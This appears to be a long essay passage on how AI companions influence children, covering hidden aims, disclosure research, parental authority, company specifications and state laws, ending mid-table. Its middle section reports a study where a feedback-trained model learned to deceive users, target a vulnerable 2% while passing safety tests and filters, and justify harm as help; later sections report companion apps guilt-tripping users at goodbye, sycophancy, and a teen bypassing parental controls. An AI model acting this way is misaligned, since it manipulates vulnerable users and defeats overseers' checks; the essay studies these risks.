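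The Primer teaches very well. In one scene, Nell has to light a fire by striking a rock against a knife, and she keeps failing until she is in tears. Then a spark lands in dry grass, and a little later a gust of wind blows dry leaves her way. Matuschak points out that the book arranges both events, because it gives her a hint whenever she gets stuck. It uses similar methods to teach her to read, to program and to examine the cells of a carrot she has grown.

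Nobody tells Nell what the book is for. Finkle-McGraw commissioned it to make young people creative and independent, and its main quests teach what its makers thought would do that. Matuschak objects that it is hard to tell whether Nell has any goals except the ones the makers considered good for her. He applies to the design the social critic Ivan Illich's phrase "our pedagogical hubris", which Illich used for the belief that people can save others by manipulating them. Matuschak calls the design immoral and asks why anyone would do to others what they wouldn't want done to themselves.

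Matuschak also argues that the secrecy defeats the book's purpose, and explains part of the reason in a note, *Nell doesn't know or share the Primer's goals*. Because Nell doesn't share those goals, the book can't give her much say in choosing the activities, and it has to make every activity fun because she has no other reason to do it. A girl who spends her childhood on puzzles set by other people, who already know the answers, gets little practice at finding her own questions. Version B may have the same flaw. If Mia reads chapter three only for the clue, she has no reason to read chapter four once the game is over.

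A parent might reply that nobody raises a small child without some hidden influence. Parents put courgettes in the cake, lose at snakes and ladders on purpose, and read bedtime stories partly because they have heard it helps with vocabulary. They couldn't explain most of this to a two-year-old. Matuschak, who appeals to how one would want to be treated, is also thinking about tools for "a capable, curious adult". Parents may do things for a toddler that such an adult would rightly resent.

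This is a good defence of hidden methods. The gust of wind in the fire scene is no worse than a father sliding the right jigsaw piece towards his daughter's hand. She knows they are doing a jigsaw and that he wants her to succeed. Announcing the help would spoil the moment.

The comparison with parents is a weaker defence of hidden aims. Parents' secrets tend to be small, and they come out. A grandmother mentions the hidden courgettes, or the child realises at seven that her father used to lose games on purpose. A child can also guess roughly what her parents want for her, because she hears them talk about it and sees what pleases them. Nell has no such clues to the Primer's aims, and the secret lasts her whole childhood. Mia would be in the same position with version A, because no ten-year-old would guess that a company wants to raise the share of users who are still active after thirty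 days.

A companion may keep some of its methods to itself, as a teacher does, but it should be open about its aims. It should answer truthfully whenever Mia asks why it does something, and it should tell her parents why without being asked. Openness also fits Nora Ammann's view that a change in someone's values is more acceptable if that person can slow, stop or redirect it, since Mia can hardly redirect a change she doesn't know about.

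### Telling a child who may not understand

A notice saying "I am an AI" doesn't explain what the companion is for. Such labels may not reduce an AI's influence, even on adults. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labeling a message as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference to how much it persuaded them, although most believed the labels.

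Telling people that a chatbot aims to persuade them works better than a simple label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one group read a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a simple label had only a small effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which a general warning also helped. The warning explained that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the chatbots may then give biased or selective information.

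Disclosure doesn't always weaken an influence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably reduce its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. The chatbot was much less persuasive when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

These results may be compatible. If somebody shows you good evidence, it hardly matters that he wants to convince you, but it matters a lot if he has left out half the story. This is only a guess, since the studies used different topics and disclosures, but it suggests a useful test for a companion, which is how much of its influence would remain if the child knew about it. Telling Mia "This game is here to get you reading" probably wouldn't put her off the otters, but telling her "I stop the story here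 so that you'll come back tomorrow" might well put her off version A.

The participants in these disclosure studies were adults, and a child may not be able to do much with the same information. In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao argues that children can't benefit from transparency without the confidence and skills to interpret what a company discloses. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* reports that children considered the quality of a teacher's explanation when deciding whether to trust it, and trusted circular explanations less. They may not always examine a voice assistant's explanations as critically.

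Other research suggests that children can use information about a chatbot's purpose if they have it. According to *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children judge a chatbot partly by whether it does what it is supposed to do. On this view, even a chatbot built to give wrong answers can be trustworthy if it does so reliably. Children also benefit from trying a chatbot out and seeing how it responds. A child who knows what her companion is for therefore has a standard to check its behavior against.

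How the explanation is worded will matter. Zhao describes contextualisation, a technique that puts an abstract idea into a familiar or fictional setting. A developer could tell Mia about a shopkeeper who always stops his story halfway so that the children have to come back to the shop, then ask her why her companion's stories end where they do. If she can't answer in her own words, the company hasn't informed her of its aim, even though it has published it.

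Honesty can also make a companion less appealing, particularly to unhappy children. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot offered warmth and commitment, saying, for example, "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings. The preferences below exclude people who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure.

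| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and committed | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Neutral and open about being AI | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The adolescents trusted the warm chatbot more and felt closer to it, but they didn't rate it as significantly more helpful. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who chose the neutral one. Anxiety scores averaged 51.3 in the first group and 44.9 in the second, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Because the chatbots differed in tone as well as openness, Kim and colleagues can't say how much of the preference came from the reminder that AI has no feelings. The adolescents also read the conversations rather than chatting themselves. Still, if a company lets children choose, those who most need a candid companion will probably be the least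 likely to pick one.

A five-year-old can't follow even the story of the shopkeeper, so the company has to explain itself to her parents instead. This requires the developers to write down an aim they are willing to let parents read. But it won't help much if the developers don't know what their companion has learned to do.

### Steering that nobody intended

An AI system can learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations,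 generated new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process. Carroll had also worked on the formal argument that such training creates an incentive to influence people, and this experiment tested whether a model would act on that incentive.

They tried four settings.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
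| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking had gone through, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Some of its replies happened to be slightly more manipulative and got better feedback, so training made such replies more common.

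At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then repeated the conversations about personal problems, using a mixed population in which most users rewarded sound advice and a few "exploitable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

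After six months, the notes Mia's companion keeps may record which evenings she was lonely, what cheered her up and how often she gave in. If training rewarded the companion for exploiting children like her, an ordinary inspection might not catch it. Suppose it targets 2% of the children who use it. An inspector who picks 50 children at random and reads all their conversations has about a 36% chance of picking none of the targets (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

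Standard safety tests did no better in the experiment. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests for flattery and toxic language and often found no more problems than in the original models. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as before training.

One of the two safeguards they also tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the harmful encouragement. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

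The other safeguard was a second AI model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This would be much harder for an outsider to spot than a lie. Similarly, if a company stopped its companion from telling Mia that it gets lonely, the companion might learn to ask her, just as she is about to go out, whether she is sure her friends are in a good mood today.

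When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning, and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. The result is still a bad sign for anyone who hopes to supervise a companion by asking it to explain itself, because the companion could argue fluently that Mia needs company tonight more than she needs sleep.

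No real person took part in the experiment, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback isn't typical of real users, and that the setting with advice on harmful actions is unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm much. The original model was tiny by today's standards, although they saw the same pattern in other models several times its size. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how often real companions manipulate children. But it does show that a model can learn to manipulate from feedback alone, even if the company has good intentions.

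### Flattery and goodbyes in real products

Flattery is the mildest behavior that such training tends to produce, and it is common in the chatbots people already use. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users' misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll comments on a study which found that models including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek often approve of users' opinions and decisions even when these are questionable. Constant agreement can make people more confident in wrong ideas and less self-critical.

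Making a chatbot warmer can make it less truthful. *Friendly AI Chatbots More Likely to Support Conspiracy Theories, Study Finds* reports that researchers at Oxford adjusted several chatbots to sound friendlier. The friendlier chatbots were 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to support users' false beliefs. A company that makes its companion warmer because children like warmth could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful.

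Children may have more to lose than adults from an AI companion that flatters them. Education Week (2026) quotes a researcher, Lee, as saying that people who use chatbots for advice take less account of other people's perspectives, and that this could matter even more for the social development of children and teenagers. Jennifer Watters, who teaches eight- and nine-year-olds in New York, has noticed that pupils who turn to chatbots for emotional support become less willing to sort out problems with each other. One teacher's impression is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, because a flattering companion won't give a child the other side of a quarrel as a friend would.

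Some companion apps go further and discourage people from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues count a message as emotional manipulation if it meets three conditions:

- it appeals to a specific emotion, such as guilt or fear of missing out
- it comes after the user has clearly signalled that she is leaving
- it tries to override that decision by exploiting emotional vulnerability

Manipulation combines pressure with elements of trickery, and it can be defined precisely enough to count cases. Researchers had a language model play the user on six companion apps. It chatted for four exchanges, said goodbye and recorded the reply. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others held something back, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken.

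In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased activity after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry enough to answer back, not because they enjoyed the conversation. A company that measured only minutes and messages would count these angry users as engaged.

They also carry a risk for the company. People who recognised the manipulation were more inclined to quit the app and criticise it, especially when the language was needy or controlling. This gives companies a reason to drop the guilt trips, but less reason to drop gentler tactics that rely on curiosity. Commercial pressure alone might therefore leave children with companions much like version A, which never begs Mia to stay but breaks off at the exciting part.

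The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed these replies. A developer may have written them into the persona's instructions, or the model may have learned them from training on engagement or from romantic fiction. The source makes no difference to the child, but a company that wants to remove the replies has to know it, because deleting a line from the instructions won't help if they come from the training. De Freitas and colleagues studied adults, so their figures don't measure how often a ten-year-old would stay.

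### How readily children follow machines

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people will sometimes give an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room has given it. Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). Participants looked at a line on a screen and said which of three other lines was the same length. Three small humanoid robots answered before them, and in 12 of the 18 rounds all three gave the same wrong answer.

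Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people who gave wrong answers on purpose, or with the robots. They made more mistakes with the people than alone, but not with the robots. Then 43 children aged seven to nine did it, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. In the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with the robots did worse than those who worked alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. That figure is a share of wrong answers, not of children, and many of the children's answers in those rounds were still correct. The children with the robots did no worse in the other six rounds, so they weren't simply distracted.

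It isn't clear why the children went along with the robots. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that they may have deferred to the adult who had brought the robots and treated them as equals. The study also had no group of children who did the task with other children, so it can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do. And giving a wrong answer about a line in front of three robots is very different from a change in what a child wants.

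Teenagers seem to need more persuading. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary-school students, who had all worked out evidence for the right answer to a geometry problem, solve it with a robot that defended a wrong one. Three students accepted the robot's answer at once, eleven accepted it after a debate, and eight never accepted it. González-Oliveras and colleagues scripted the robot's mistake rather than using a language model, but they chose the task because language models can make such mistakes just as fluently. Because the study had so few students and no comparison group, they offer their explanations only as hypotheses. One is that students who often use conversational AI may resist less.

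A machine has more influence when it sounds certain. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students followed a robot more often when it seemed certain, though many still followed it when it expressed doubt. Companions could therefore reduce their influence somewhat by admitting uncertainty. If Mia asks whether she should give up the violin, her companion could say, "I don't know, and your teacher would have a better idea." That answer is honest and less likely to settle the question for her than a confident one.

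Children don't copy everything a machine does. For *Who will you imitate?*, researchers played an imitation game at a school with children and a robot that sometimes made odd movements. The children said afterwards that they had copied the robot, but videos showed that they copied it less than they claimed. They may have given the answer they thought the adults wanted. A company therefore can't find out how much its companion influences children just by asking them.

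These experiments mostly test answers and movements rather than what a child likes. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes one study of tastes, in which 89 children in Singapore, aged three to six, went along with healthier food choices when other children who weren't in the room had endorsed them. A companion could use the same method by telling Mia what other children are reading. It is unclear whether this would work as well when the endorsement comes from a machine, or whether the effect would last beyond the next meal.

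### One point in eight weeks

The best direct test of covert influence by a chatbot suggests that such influence is surprisingly weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Another used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

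Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that make people sit through an openly persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to have one.

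Even the effects of open persuasion fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately, but by only 1.9 points when researchers contacted them again in September 2026. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies haven't carried over to the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to the technology.

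This result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can talk anyone into anything given enough time. Parents can take some comfort from it, but for several reasons it may not apply to a child's tastes and habits.

The covert chatbot could argue its case only when economic policy came up. Few people discuss that with a chatbot every day, so some participants may have heard very little of its case. Mia's companion talks to her most evenings and can bring up books or the violin at any time, so it could make more covert attempts at persuasion in two weeks than the chatbot made in eight.

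The participants also already had an opinion for the chatbot to argue against. A party, a newspaper and friends often keep reinforcing an adult's political views. A ten-year-old who has never read a detective story has no opinion of them yet, and it is presumably easier to give her a first opinion than to reverse one an adult already holds.

Habits matter even more, because they don't depend much on opinions. Version A can get Mia to stop practising the violin by messaging her at half past four often enough, without convincing her that the violin is pointless. She then plays worse and enjoys it less. A weekly survey of her views on the violin might have shown no change until she had already stopped. Fading is also less of an obstacle, because a companion can repeat its influence every day and a habit partly maintains itself.

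Mia's attachment to the companion may increase its influence on her. A child may want to like what her friend likes, whereas people who use a chatbot to draft emails have no particular wish to please it. Research on conformity gives some support to this, but it used robots that gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and such robots are a poor model of a friend.

There are also reasons to expect a companion to have less influence on children than on adults. Mia's parents can see whether she is practising, whereas nobody can see an adult's views on tariffs. Her friends have their own tastes and will tell her if hers are embarrassing. Adults have long tried to interest children in books meant to be good for them, with mixed results. Children's enthusiasms also pass quickly, so a taste that a companion encouraged in March might be gone by May whatever the companion did.

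A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If one person in a hundred changed their answer to a yes-or-no question and nobody else did, the result would shift by 1 percentage point. Among 100,000 children, that would be 1,000 children. Velez and colleagues designed their chatbot to argue with everyone in its group, but a companion that had learned to focus on the most dependent 2% could change those children greatly while barely changing the average across all children.

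## Whom the assistant should serve when child, parent and company disagree

Mia asks her AI companion to help her write a letter persuading her parents to let her quit the violin. Her father has already asked it to encourage her to practise. The company wants the conversation to last as long as possible. Even if the companion is open about its aims, it still has to choose which of the three to serve.

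It could act as the child's own agent, as her parents' delegate, as the company's product within whatever limits the law sets, or as a trustee that owes its loyalty to her interests. On an ordinary evening all four might behave alike. They differ in cases like these:

- Mia, at ten, wants to stop playing the violin and her parents want her to continue.
- Mia, at fourteen, asks private questions about whether God exists and whether it means anything that she keeps thinking about a girl in her class.
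- A child tells the companion that her father hits her.
- A father asks the companion to instil a belief in his daughter without telling her.

### What gives parents authority

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) derives parents' power from their duty to look after children who can't yet look after themselves. This is a better answer than the old one, that a child is her parents' to direct because they made her. Adoptive parents have the same authority as other parents, and making a person doesn't give you ownership of her. If Locke is right, parents' power shrinks as the child needs less care. A father who makes his daughter work in the family shop until midnight also exceeds that power, because he isn't using it for her benefit.

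If parents' authority exists only for Mia's good, as Locke argues, perhaps it should go to whoever would do the best job. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift reply in *Family Values* (2014) that a child needs a close and lasting relationship with particular adults who have some freedom to run it their own way, and that adults have an interest in such relationships too. Parents therefore only have to be good enough, and handing children over to the best-qualified adults would destroy much of what makes family life good for them.

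In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Victoria Gillick, a mother who objected to doctors giving girls under 16 contraceptive advice without their parents' consent. The majority held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child understands enough to decide for herself. Lord Denning had earlier described a parental right that "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

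The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) has much the same structure. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official decisions about her, so they carry great weight but aren't automatically decisive. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' guidance of a child as long as it fits her evolving capacities, which means she should do more for herself as she becomes able to. Article 12 gives any child who can form her own views the right to express them on matters affecting her, such as the violin, but not the right to decide. Adults must give her views weight according to her age and maturity.

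The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is the nearest thing to an international agreement on this question, and it gives neither parents nor children full authority. It binds states rather than companies, and the United States, where many of the companies are based, has signed but not ratified it. In a 2021 comment on the digital world, the UN committee that oversees the Convention added that parents' monitoring of a child's online activity should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities.

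### Lending that authority to a machine

Parents regularly lend their authority to babysitters, schools and swimming coaches. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought a father could delegate part of his power to a schoolmaster, who received as much as his job required. Parents can't lend more authority than they have, and they remain responsible for choosing somebody suitable and for noticing if the arrangement goes wrong.

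By that standard, a parent can easily delegate a fixed rule to a machine, such as turning the tablet off at nine, but decisions that need judgement are harder to delegate. A babysitter who has been told "bed at eight" will let a child stay up if she is sobbing about something at school, and the parents rely on this without mentioning it. A companion might make sensible exceptions too, but the parents have met the babysitter, and she will be much the same person next month. A company can update its companion overnight, so the one that parents trusted with Mia's evenings in March may behave rather differently by June.

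If Brighouse and Swift are right about what parental authority is for, there is a further limit on what parents should hand over to the assistant. Parents who handed over bedtime stories, comforting after quarrels and arguments about God would keep their formal authority but lose the relationship that justified it. Doing this regularly might harm the child, though an occasional evening off does not.

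The companion also serves the company that provides it, like a babysitter who is paid by a toy company and reports to it each night on what the children like. Before leaving their children with such a babysitter, most parents would want to know what else the company had asked for.

### Four kinds of loyalty

Howard Cohen wanted children to have agents who would advise them and whom they could refuse. Lawyers already do something similar. In American abuse and neglect cases, a guardian ad litem tells the court what would be best for the child. A child's attorney, under standards the American Bar Association approved in 1996, owes her the same loyalty and confidentiality as an adult client. Other people in court already argue for what they think is good for the child, so somebody has to present her side. A companion could do this at home, and Mia would probably tell it more if she knew it worked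 for her.

But the companion would influence the instructions Mia gives it. A lawyer may see a child a handful of times, while a companion talks with her most evenings. Version A could lead Mia to depend on it and then act on her wish to see more of it. A companion that acted purely as the child's agent would also have to follow a five-year-old's instructions.

Parents are better placed to give instructions because they know Mia, will still be around next year, and have to answer for what happens to her. Making the companion their delegate also spares a company from deciding how a stranger's child should live. But the companion would then follow the parents' bad instructions as well as their good ones, and a teenager who knows that everything reaches her mother will stop asking it questions. *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an article by a researcher at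 the American research institute RAND, describes a survey in which nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Nearly two-thirds of them hadn't told anyone. That is a reason to involve adults, but some of these young people might have kept their troubles entirely to themselves if the chatbots had reported to parents.

The third position treats the companion as a product like any other. Nobody expects a bicycle manufacturer to be loyal to the child who rides its bicycle. The manufacturer obeys the safety rules, parents decide whether to buy, and courts handle what goes wrong. If companions were treated this way, elected legislators would set the limits in public, and nobody would have to trust a company's theory of a good childhood. But a companion, unlike a bicycle, can learn which children find it hardest to stop using it. Legislators can forbid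 only what they have thought of, and within those limits the company may do whatever makes money, which might include bedtime cliffhangers.

In law, a fiduciary is anyone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes another person loyalty and care because that person depends on them. A trustee is a fiduciary who manages something for another person's benefit. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" because they know so much about their users and the users can't check what they do. A child is about as dependent as a user can be. A trustee who manages money that Mia's grandmother left her doesn't take orders from Mia or her parents, and it would be natural to ask the same of an AI companion that shapes how she spends her evenings.

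Lina Khan and David Pozen answered Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of American companies already owe duties to their shareholders, and that a firm that makes its money from its users' attention can hardly put those users first without changing its business. Balkin replies that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems legally right, but Khan and Pozen's practical worry remains, because a court would have to enforce the duty against a company with a strong incentive to interpret it in its own favor.

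Nobody has settled whether playing the violin is in Mia's interests, but a companion could still act as her trustee, because the strictest fiduciary duties are mostly prohibitions. A trustee mustn't profit at the beneficiary's expense, mustn't serve someone with a conflicting interest, and must account for what he has done. The companion would protect Mia's interests where they are clear, as with sleep or safety, and otherwise leave the decision to her and her parents. This makes trusteeship the most defensible of the four positions. It becomes dangerous only if the company treats "bound to her interests" as permission to control her life.

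### What developers have written down

In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The models should put a teenager's safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and sources of help, treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and be clear about what to expect. They should also take extra care when a teenager asks them to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. A pure agent would keep the secret, so OpenAI has rejected that position for teenagers.

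Under OpenAI's Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, the company sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. This ranking has no separate place for parents. A father can change some settings on his daughter's account, but she is the user in her conversations.

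The new Spec also limits how far the model may decide for people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on choices that people may regret, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. Under that rule, a companion could tell Mia that people who give up an instrument sometimes miss it, but not act on a guess that at thirty she would be glad she had kept playing. The rule works well for adults but is less helpful when a child is up past her bedtime, because that decision isn't hers alone.

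OpenAI has also said publicly that it intends to optimise its models' replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A company that kept this promise would behave more like a trustee than an ordinary seller. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI can also rewrite the Spec whenever it likes, as it did in August, whereas a trustee can't change the terms of a trust because they have become inconvenient.

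Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has dealt with the problem mainly by keeping children out. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* contrasts its rule that users must be over 18 with OpenAI's view that young people who don't practise with AI will be less prepared for adult life. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude recognises that children may reach the model anyway, for instance through another company's app. Claude should then suit its responses to their age, but should not assume on thin evidence that someone is a child. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against them. The constitution also accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection. This is a reasonable test for adults but a weak one for children, because the reliance may have shaped their later judgement.

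Neither company's rules help Mia much. At ten, she is too young for both ChatGPT and Claude, so OpenAI's principles for teenagers don't cover her, although plenty of children her age use chatbots.

### What parents can see and change

For older children, OpenAI has moved some of the responsibility for safety away from parents. *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) says this responsibility shouldn't fall primarily on parents or young people. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that switches on automatically when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that she is under 18. Parents who link their account to hers can also set hours when she can't use it, choose times when it helps her study instead of giving answers, and receive alerts in a limited range of high-risk situations. OpenAI limits the information in these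 alerts.

The teenager has to accept the link, and as the RAND researcher notes in the Los Angeles Times, either side can end it. This gives her a veto over her parents' controls, which is less odd at sixteen than it would be at ten. The automatic protections matter more for a teenager whose parents never set up controls, provided OpenAI can tell her age. It hasn't published what share of teenagers its system recognises.

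Independent tests suggest that parents shouldn't rely on these features. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried over 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A pupil could get out of the study hours her parents had set by deleting a short prefix from her message. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, which if anything makes such a harsh report more credible.

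Even if the alerts worked perfectly, somebody would have to choose what triggers them, and parents and experts disagree about that. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu and colleagues interviewed 26 parents and developmental psychology experts and showed them extracts from young people's real conversations with AI companions. Parents tended to treat a single event, such as one mention of suicide or flirting, as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Parents also wanted broader oversight, whereas experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis and to give the young people themselves more protection.

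This small interview study can't show how common either attitude is, but both have some merit. Parents would rather get many false alarms than miss a real emergency, while experts have seen teenagers become less willing to talk after repeated false alarms. A companion that alerts parents only in serious and urgent cases, and tells the child beforehand that it will, seems a fair compromise. The results on new accounts are troubling even by the experts' standard, since a teenager who openly describes suicidal thoughts may be in a crisis on the first evening she uses the companion.

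### How California and New York divide the power

California and New York passed laws in 2026 that take quite different approaches to who decides. California's, also known as Adam's Law, gives parents control over several settings and forbids some conduct outright. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. New York's *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) adds an Article 48 that forbids a list of features for anyone under 18.

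| | California's SB 1119 | New York's Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on, with some leeway from age 16 | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Time and notifications | One hour per session, two hours a day and no push notifications, unless a parent changes this | No fixed limits |
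| Relationship with the child | No romantic interest and no claim to understand her through a special bond | No claim or hint of any personal relationship, professional relationship or role as an authority figure |
| Secrecy | No encouraging her to hide her use or get round parental controls | No encouraging her to keep the conversations secret |
| What parents can loosen | The settings for memory, notifications and time | Nothing |
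| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and a child who suffers actual harm or her parent | The state attorney general |

California lets parents control some protections but not others. Parents can adjust the default settings, and can cut off access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are, so a teenager can't loosen them by breaking the link. Companies must also take reasonable measures, which parents can't switch off, to stop a companion from flattering a child excessively, discouraging her from taking breaks or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

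New York's Article 48 makes no exception to any of its prohibitions for parental consent, so a mother who wants her son's companion to be his friend can't authorise it. A company can't avoid liability through its terms of service either, because the law voids any contract clause that waives liability for a violation or shifts it to somebody else. According to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, but families can't bring their own suits under the law.

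The New York law also reaches well beyond companion apps. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), it covers almost any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. It applies once the company actually knows that a user is a minor, but companies must check ages by an approved method before offering the listed features to anyone.

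An AI companion that remembers a child and keeps up a relationship with her is therefore close to illegal in New York. Mia's companion could still help with fractions or tell a story about otters, but it couldn't call itself her friend, present an opinion on the violin as its own, ask unprompted how she is feeling, or bring up last week's lesson. In California it could do some of this once her parents had turned on its memory.

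New York's approach makes sense if these features are like lead paint, which parents can't authorise for their own child's toys. It also protects parents from pressure. Version A is very well placed to get Mia to beg her father to turn on notifications, and in California the decision would be his. California's approach makes more sense if the effects depend on the child. A boy who finds conversation difficult might benefit from practising with a companion that remembers what he found hard yesterday, and his parents are more likely to know this than the legislature. Nobody has good enough evidence yet to say which features are like lead paint.

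New York's wording will also cause disputes. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who says that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells Mia her essay is good may be encouraging her or flattering her. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports a complaint from Tech:NYC, an industry group, that children could lose tools that help them learn. The industry would object to most limits, but this complaint will prove fair if companies respond to vague rules by shutting teenagers out.

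Neither law gives the child much say. In California her parents choose the settings, and in New York the legislature has chosen for everyone. Under Article 12 of the Convention, somebody should at least ask her opinion. A company could do this by letting her request a change and explain her reasons to her parents.

### The four cases

Here is roughly what a companion would do in each case if it held consistently to one position.

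| | Child's agent | Parents' delegate | Company's product | Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violin | Writes the letter Mia wants | Encourages her to practise | Whichever keeps her using it | Helps her put her case honestly and leaves the decision to the family |
| Private questions at fourteen | Answers and tells nobody | Answers as her parents wish and reports to them | Follows its privacy policy | Answers and keeps it private, short of serious danger |
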